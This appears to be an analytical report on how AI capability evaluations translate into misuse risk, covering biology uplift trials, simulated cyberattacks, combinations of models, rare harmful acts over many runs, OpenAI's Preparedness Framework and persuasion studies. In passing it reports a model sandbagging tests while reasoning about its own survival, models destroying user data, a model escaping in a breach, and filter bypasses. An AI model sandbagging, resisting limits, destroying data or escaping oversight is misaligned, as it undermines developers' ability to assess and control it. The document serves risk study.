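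The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 then made the right DNA, so the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people who requested materials used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41% instead of the 21% calculated from the original count.

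This makes the gap between tests and practice look less permanent. Choosing the pieces was a purely computational step, where you would expect a language model to be most useful, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly written prompts, which novices often write. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who found the right plan were perhaps more careful at the bench too.

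People who think biology tests overstate the risk usually point to practical skill. Researchers call it tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is difficult to write down or teach. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and waiting for a virus to appear. In the Active Site trial, which compared people with and without AI models, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

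Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A novice can learn to handle liquids and keep equipment sterile in days with supervision or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol on schedule and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

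The Active Site results partly support them. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher, which was better than the researchers had expected. But most participants failed at the later tasks, which an attacker would also need to complete. Eight weeks of part-time work may also have been too short, since a determined person could spend a year on it.

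An attacker with the necessary skills would still need a laboratory and materials, and the trial removed most of that obstacle. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks that nobody had to join together. Epoch AI cites virology experts who describe suitable laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Even the low completion rates in the trial could therefore be higher than a novice would achieve alone. Many people already have access to such laboratories through their work, so the trial's conditions are realistic for them, but they are also less likely to need a chatbot's help with the basics.

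Organisation matters too, because a complicated project depends on knowledge spread across several people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, buildings and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but caused no known infections, partly because it used a strain suitable for vaccines. A model could have warned the sect about the strain, so good advice can matter. It is less clear that a model could have fixed the management of a secretive group whose members were afraid to report failure to their leader.

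Few people want to cause an outbreak, and fewer have the means to try. A multiplier of 1.42 on so few serious attempts adds few expected attacks, although even one could be catastrophic if it spread.

### Harder tests and stronger models

Epoch AI reviewed the biological testing of eight AI developers in June 2025. It found no published information about such tests from four of them. Among the others, multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public tests of this kind. Epoch AI considers a low score good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score highly ambiguous.

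The less standard evaluations were also hard to interpret, because some details were withheld. In its trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, which could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the grading scheme. Some secrecy is justified because the details could help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether a result overstates the danger.

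The main reply to this review is that it is out of date. Models have improved greatly, and newer tests are more demanding. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and getting past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

This reply is right about the pace of change, but it only answers part of the objection. Harder tests of computer-based skill still measure only that skill, and sceptics doubt that attackers are held back by a lack of it. Stronger models would narrow the gap to the extent that it came from wrong advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, but they would not supply a laboratory. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio itself regards uplift studies as the strongest evidence of biological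 risk, while arguing that evaluations have an important place below them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for more precise threat models and for tests with clear controls and more realistic conditions.

Epoch AI warns that laboratory trials will overstate how much a model helps an attacker if the task is too simple or if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They will understate it if they are too short or if the participants are less determined than a real attacker. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests had made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

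### Simulated networks without defenders

In a 2025 position paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued that assessments of hacking risk should consider whether attackers would adopt a tool and how much damage they could do with it, as well as what the model can do. When they tested models as assistants for hackers, the models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this use to be moderate because it gave attackers a limited operational advantage.

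Knowledge tests can greatly overstate a model's hacking ability. In Meta's tests, four open models scored between 61% and 71% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Meta then gave them ten practice machines to break into, with information about the weaknesses and ten attempts at each. When a model failed at a step, it received the result of that step and could carry on. None of the models fully took over any of the machines.

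More realistic exercises also involve compromises. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with internet access might look up a known flaw instead of discovering one, in which case the test wouldn't measure discovery. If testers cut off the internet, they remove something nearly every real attacker has.

AISI built a more realistic exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By May, one model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help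 Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model that finished 6 times also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

The networks in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview lacked security features that real ones often have. Nobody was watching for intruders, no defensive software was running, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started inside the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

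Defenders could stop most attacks even with a small chance of catching the intruder at each step. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that somebody noticed the intruder and shut it out, only about 19% of attacks would get through all the steps unnoticed. A model that finishes 30% of the time without defenders would then finish about 6% of the time with them. The 30% is uncertain, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. A model that knew it had to stay hidden might also choose quieter methods, so the calculation could exaggerate the effect of defenders.

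Two pieces of evidence suggest that the absence of defenders in capability tests is becoming less of a reason for reassurance. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, tested models on a defended network and scored each one on what traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors confirmed it had done. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end, though the firm had given the models no supporting software. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face reached a real company's production systems, although the test that led to it was artificial.

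Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that assessments probably now need active defenders because simpler settings no longer challenge the models. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Tests of the same model would give very different risk estimates for a company with a skilled security team and a small clinic with unpatched computers.

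Low success rates are also less reassuring for hacking than for biology. A failed attempt to grow a virus uses up weeks of work and scarce materials, but a failed intrusion may use little more than computing time. In the example above, a criminal with a foothold in 1,000 networks would take over about 60 of them at a 6% success rate. Whether the simulated network overstates the risk therefore depends partly on whether the worry is an attack on one well-protected target or many poorly protected ones.

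### Safety as a property of the setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that the risk from a model depends on the context in which it is used. For example, a persuasive email to a company's customers may have identical text whether a marketing department or a fraudster sends it, so a model writing the email has no way to distinguish the two. The harm comes from a link or attachment that the model has no access to, and from what the sender does with the reply. They conclude that defences against misuse, such as email filters, should mostly sit outside the model.

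*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Better test scores do not by themselves give a system power. People also have to build products around it, learn to use it and trust it with important decisions, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades in many areas. The Active Site trial fits this view well, since people with access to expert-level models mostly failed to get results with them.

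The claim that safety is not a model property is correct in the sense that nobody can determine the risk from the model alone, but the model's capabilities still matter. Whether a house burns down depends on candles, smoke alarms and the fire service as well as on how flammable its curtains are, and regulators still have good reason to test curtains. Two models in the same setting can pose different risks, and a developer has far more control over its model than over every clinic's network.

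The strongest objection to this argument is that the buffers it describes depend on a person having to act on the model's output. In the Active Site trial, beginners had to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the steps by hand. An agent that acts on its own needs its user to do much less of this. Liu and colleagues found that scripts written by o4-mini, a 2025 model, made a laboratory robot assemble DNA with the expected sequence in three experiments. On AISI's simulated network, nobody had to carry out the 32 steps for the model.

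Slow adoption may offer little protection either. Hospitals and banks are slow to adopt AI partly because they are held responsible for its mistakes and need it to be reliable. A criminal has no regulator to satisfy, and may find a tool worth using even if it fails seven times out of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will use the same tools, and that limiting an agent's permissions and monitoring it carefully will work however capable it is. That is a good reason to invest in these protections, but it doesn't show that they are already in place.

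The buffers will probably shrink at different speeds. Someone still has to buy, supply and maintain a laboratory robot, and a DNA order still goes through a company that may screen it, although in tests agents beat the median expert at evading that screening. Software attacks have no comparable physical stage. If agents keep improving, high hacking scores will probably become a good guide to what an unaided attacker can do sooner than high virology scores will.

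## When capability thresholds understate the risk

A model that scores below a capability threshold may still be dangerous. The test may have missed an ability, or another system may supply an ability that the model lacks. A harmful act that is too rare to appear in testing may become likely over millions of runs. The harm may come from something that no threshold covers, or the rule that triggers safeguards may be too narrow.

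### Abilities that a test misses

OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy describes any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that policy, objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. A safety case needs that upper bound if it argues that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

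A model can fail a test by chance even if it has the ability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model released in February, describes 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, but this may have been due to chance rather than lower ability. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts fails all 16 about 44% of the time, and a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts does so about 85% of the time. An attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed with either model.

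Results also depend on how long testers persist. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When the model stopped early in tests by the security company Irregular, often because it gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, the testers made it continue instead of recording a failure.

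A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on biology or chemistry questions, even when its instructions gave it no goal that a high score would threaten. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert behaviour overall, and the system card doesn't report how much sandbagging lowered any score. Sandbagging is still harder to correct for than bad luck, because more attempts don't help if the model sandbags in all of them.

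Some abilities appear only after testing, when people build better tools around a model or have several copies work together. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. If that ratio held for a model that solved 15% of a developer's test tasks by itself, a team would solve about 65%, crossing a 50% threshold. The ratio may be much smaller on other tasks, since a large multiple is easier to reach from a low score.

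### Several systems, each judged safe

Many harmful projects have a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that looks suspicious. A strong commercial model will help with the difficult part because the request gives it no reason to refuse, and a weaker model with few restrictions can do the rest.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested models alone and in combination on 300 tasks that asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest commercial model in the experiment, succeeded at none of them because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a downloadable model, usually complied but lacked the skill, and succeeded at about 3% at best. Together they succeeded at 43%. A red team that searched Claude 3 Opus for harmful output would have found none, because it wrote only ordinary, secure code.

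The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4 graded the results and Claude 3 Opus helped write the tasks, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump that large. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, a downloadable model that was already better at these tasks. It succeeded at 24% of them alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. As downloadable models improve, they may need less help with tasks like these, and combining models may matter mainly for harder ones.

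Success generally rose when either model was stronger. A commercial model that was safe at release can therefore become more dangerous when another company publishes a better model to pair with it. Marginal-risk assessments often compare a new model with each existing model separately, which would miss this effect.

Providers also have trouble detecting this kind of misuse because each request looks legitimate. In a related danger, an attacker might split a campaign into many small steps that seem harmless. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks in its GPT-5.3-Codex report and describes it as under-studied.

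### Rare acts over many runs

If a model has a chance p of a harmful act in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each run is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n runs are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in a million.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one harmful act |
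|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Over a million runs, the expected number of harmful acts is one. The chance of at least one is only 63%, because some sets of a million runs contain two or more.

A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of finding no break-ins if they occurred at the rate implied by Anthropic's six in 141,006 runs. Even a harmful act that occurs in 0.3% of runs has a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs, yet it would occur about 3,000 times in a million runs.

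The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity filter that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the filter stopped about 99.25% of individual tries. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and might notice someone making 200 attempts.

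Real runs are often not independent. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has a faulty setup that makes the model act harmfully in one run in 1,000. The average rate is again one in a million, but a customer with a million runs now has only about a 0.1% chance of any harmful act, while a customer with the faulty setup would have about 1,000 harmful acts.

The chance also varies between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. If the requests have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

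1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of the total often comes from a few unusually effective requests, which a small test probably won't include. The researchers therefore forecast how effective the most effective request will be in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). A result from the statistics of extreme events implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests should raise the top score by about the same amount. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the top score in the larger set.

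For example, suppose the worst request in 100 typically has a score of −2 (an elicitation probability of about 0.06%) and the worst in 1,000 a score of −1.5 (about 1.1%). Extending the line gives a score of −1 (about 6.6%) for the worst in 10,000 and −0.5 (about 19%) for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably find nothing, yet a set of 100,000 would contain a request that works about one time in five.

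The researchers checked the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using older Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

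These forecasts are useful as warnings but imprecise. If a forecast of 5% is off by a factor of ten, the true value could be 0.5% or 50%. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of requests as the testers, but an attacker would change a request that failed.

### Harms outside the list

A threshold can only catch the abilities that a developer chooses to track. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would track a risk if it met five criteria:

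- It is plausible.
- It is measurable.
- It is severe.
- It is net new, so it adds something to existing dangers.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people could not stop it in time or could not undo it.

OpenAI used the criteria to select three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy, sandbagging and several other abilities in a second group for further research. Persuasion, which the earlier policy had tracked, went into neither group. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

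thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. He thinks this might be adequate for mild persuasion but not for the highest level in the earlier policy, an AI that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. He guesses that OpenAI dropped persuasion because its harms seemed neither instantaneous nor irremediable, and he disputes this because people whom an AI has persuaded may not want to undo the effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the opposite view that removing persuasion was right, although its author remains somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

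*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

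| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead in persuasion seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

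In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the AI's effect on a new donation decision was not detectable either.

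After this study, it is hard to argue that AI persuasion is unmeasurable or adds nothing to what people can already do. The decay of the effect gives some support to OpenAI's decision, since a belief that fades within months is not obviously irremediable. But a vote or donation still counts after the belief behind it has faded, and a campaign could repeat the conversation just before an election. The results are also far from the highest level in the old policy. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody tried to get them to act against their own interests. I think this is enough evidence to study persuasion as a possible severe risk, but not enough to show that it meets all five criteria.

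Other groups recommend thresholds for a wider range of areas. Newman and colleagues, who work on AI security at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend thresholds in eight areas, including persuasion, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

Some harms need no dangerous ability. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to try to destroy data when they came across changes the user had made during a task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. A much weaker model could destroy the same data. A chatbot also needs no special skill to flatter a user who plans to stop taking essential medicine, or to become a lonely person's only company. A less capable model might do more damage in such cases because it would be worse at recognising them. thezvi notes that Google's safety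 approach has separate categories for mistakes and for dangers from several AI systems interacting, and that OpenAI's policy has neither.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. At that level, OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards against misuse. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, when the company uses the model widely inside its own systems. OpenAI released the model without completing the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI explained in the system card that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex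 had this ability.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy. The accusation had legal weight because a California law, SB 53, has required major AI companies since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the policy did not look ambiguous to him. The wording does seem to have been unclear, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* left open in 2025 whether the safeguards also depended on long-range autonomy. But, as the Midas Project argued, OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release.

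The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described progress towards models that can "work autonomously for hours or even days". The system card also cited the model's performance in simulated attacks as a sign of better long-horizon autonomy. OpenAI had never defined how much autonomy its threshold required, so neither side could show whether the model met it.

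OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that capability. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity rule to autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. Its main defence is that it had seen no sign that the model tended to sabotage work or try to escape. It was already monitoring internal use of the model, but it reviewed activity only after the fact and admitted that this would not be an adequate safeguard against misalignment.

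The dispute resumed after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026). Those models were newer, so the incident does not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards. But it shows a weakness in any safeguard that starts only when a company recognises a capability. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its existing policy.

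### Which gaps a threshold scheme could close

A threshold that counted every path to harm wouldn't help a developer decide which systems need the most protection. Every system would exceed it, because any chatbot can make mistakes, flatter its users, contribute an innocent-looking part to a harmful project, or misbehave once in a billion runs. Existing thresholds are still worth improving, because developers can narrow several of the gaps while keeping most systems below the threshold.

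A narrow trigger is the easiest problem to fix. OpenAI could specify how much autonomy counts and require the safeguards whenever a model is High in cybersecurity and the company can't rule out that much autonomy. This would affect only models already rated High, so the scheme would still distinguish them from the rest.

A safety margin would help with abilities that tests miss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends adding a conservative estimate of what better testing would find, and Newman and colleagues also want margins of safety. With a threshold of 60% and a margin of 15 points, a model that scored 48% would be treated as scoring 63%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof had a similar effect, and *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* praised it for this. However, a margin will also lead to restrictions on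 some harmless models. It is less reliable against sandbagging, because nobody knows how far a sandbagging model's score is below its real ability.

Developers can test only some of the combinations of models that might be dangerous. They could test a new model together with the best downloadable ones, and repeat the test when a stronger one appears. But 20 models already make 190 possible pairs, before counting groups of three or different ways of dividing the work. Even if a test clearly showed that a combination was dangerous, the commercial developer would face a difficult choice, because refusing the harmless part of a harmful project would mean refusing the same request from legitimate customers.

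A capability threshold can't account for scale, because the number of runs is not a property of the model. A developer could require a new review each time usage grows tenfold, or set a risk threshold, such as a limit on the expected number of harmful acts. Persuasion could return to the list with a measurable level, perhaps a comparison with professional canvassers. Capability thresholds can't cover errors, flattery and dependence, because these don't require a dangerous ability. Product testing, monitoring and users' complaints are better ways to find them.

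In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, based on general capability instead of a list of dangerous abilities. Before passing each level, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with whether they could adequately monitor the system's behaviour. Such a threshold could catch a danger that nobody had thought to list. But OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and developers could not tell from a better score which harm to prepare for.

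## Calculating risk from capability findings

For misuse, an analyst can turn the five premises in the argument from a test score to a risk into numbers and multiply them together. The product is the harm that a system adds in a year:

extra harm per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that get the system's help × (chance of success with help − chance of success without it) × harm per success

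Safeguards and limits on access determine the share of attempts that get help. The difference in brackets depends on the system's capability and on how well it works in real conditions. A capability test is evidence only about the chance of success with help. A laboratory trial such as Active Site's gives a better estimate of that chance because it measures what people achieve with the system.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year to cause an outbreak, and half of them get help from an AI system despite its safeguards. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time without help and 0.5% of the time with it. The ten assisted attempts then produce 0.04 extra successes a year, or one every 25 years on average. If each success kills 10,000 people, the system adds 400 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die. If the developer improves the safeguards so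 that only 5% of attempts get help, the system adds 40 expected deaths a year, but its score on a capability test stays the same.

These figures are for marginal risk. Without the system, people would cause 200 expected deaths a year (20 × 0.1% × 10,000), so the total is 600 with the weaker safeguards and 240 with the stronger ones.

The formula also assumes that the system does not change the number of attempts. If the prospect of help led to ten more attempts a year, and half of the resulting 30 got help, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.02 to 0.09 a year. The system would then add 700 expected deaths a year instead of 400.

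### How the uncertainty grows

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, so some will usually cancel out. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, the squares of their errors add. Four equal errors therefore combine into one that is √4 = 2 times as large. Doubling an error on a logarithmic scale squares the factor, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9. The estimate of 400 deaths could be anywhere from about 44 to 3,600.

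Better capability tests would narrow this range only slightly. Even if testers knew the gain in success exactly, the other three factors would leave the product uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 (3^√3).

If all four errors went in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 81. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume the factors are independent, usually without justification. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. Analysts could model these connections explicitly, but even with ten factors they would have 45 pairs to consider.

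The uncertainty also raises the average above the median. If the median estimate is 400 and there is a 90% chance that the truth lies within a factor of nine of it, the average is nearly 1,000, assuming a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. A few very bad possibilities account for most of the difference. Two analysts who agree about everything could therefore publish quite different numbers if one reports the median and the other the average.

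### Forecasts of an epidemic

One way to estimate risk is to ask people for the final figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

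Experts in the study also estimated the effect of protective measures, but in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and made the models hard to misuse, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That fall can't all be attributed to safeguards on AI, because screening DNA orders would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

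Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used six factors to estimate the risk of epidemics started by one person or a very small group: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The estimates come from case studies of bioterrorism, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

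In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, and also helps people plan an attack. With 20 million such graduates, the number of capable people rises from about 200,000 to 2.2 million. Righetti also assumes that these graduates would be twice as likely to try. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

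The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, or about one-seventh to twelve times the central estimate. These factors of seven and twelve are close to the factor of nine in the invented example.

Some of the inputs are very hard to check. Multiplying the rounded figures for the world without AI help implies that someone able to make the virus tries to do so about once every 60 years, without accounting for those the authorities would stop. Historical records are too short to distinguish that rate from once every 20 years or once every 200.

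Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. Righetti's numbers may have influenced theirs, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent calculations would be.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute built around the Active Site trial. The 77 participants were 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They also estimated how the risk would change if a later trial found a larger benefit from AI.

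| Source | Harm | Assumed finding | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | AI matches a top team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Half of non-experts can make influenza with AI | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Ten percentage points more graduates can make such a virus, and AI helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
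| Reviewers of Righetti | The same | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices succeed in the laboratory with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The reviewers' increase for lone attackers, 0.5 percentage points, is close to the follow-up survey's 0.4. The survey started from a higher figure because it also counted accidental releases and other kinds of attacker, so its increase was roughly twofold, compared with six or seven times for lone attackers.

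Participants disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the follow-up, a quarter of them put the initial risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so estimates from the two groups differed by a factor of at least 200. The range narrowed considerably after participants learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group rather than from better evidence.

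### Safeguards measured as lost time

Safeguards often slow an attacker down, which the simple formula leaves out because it treats each attempt as either getting help or not. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses an "uplift model" to turn that delay into a risk estimate. The model covers novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

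The expected harm in a year is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates R without the AI assistant and again with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

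To get p(t) for the protected assistant, the developer starts with an estimate for an unprotected one and adds the delay that safeguards cause. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records the time E(r) that it takes them to get round the safeguards for r requests. If a user would make Q requests a day with no safeguards, then r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days:

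p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

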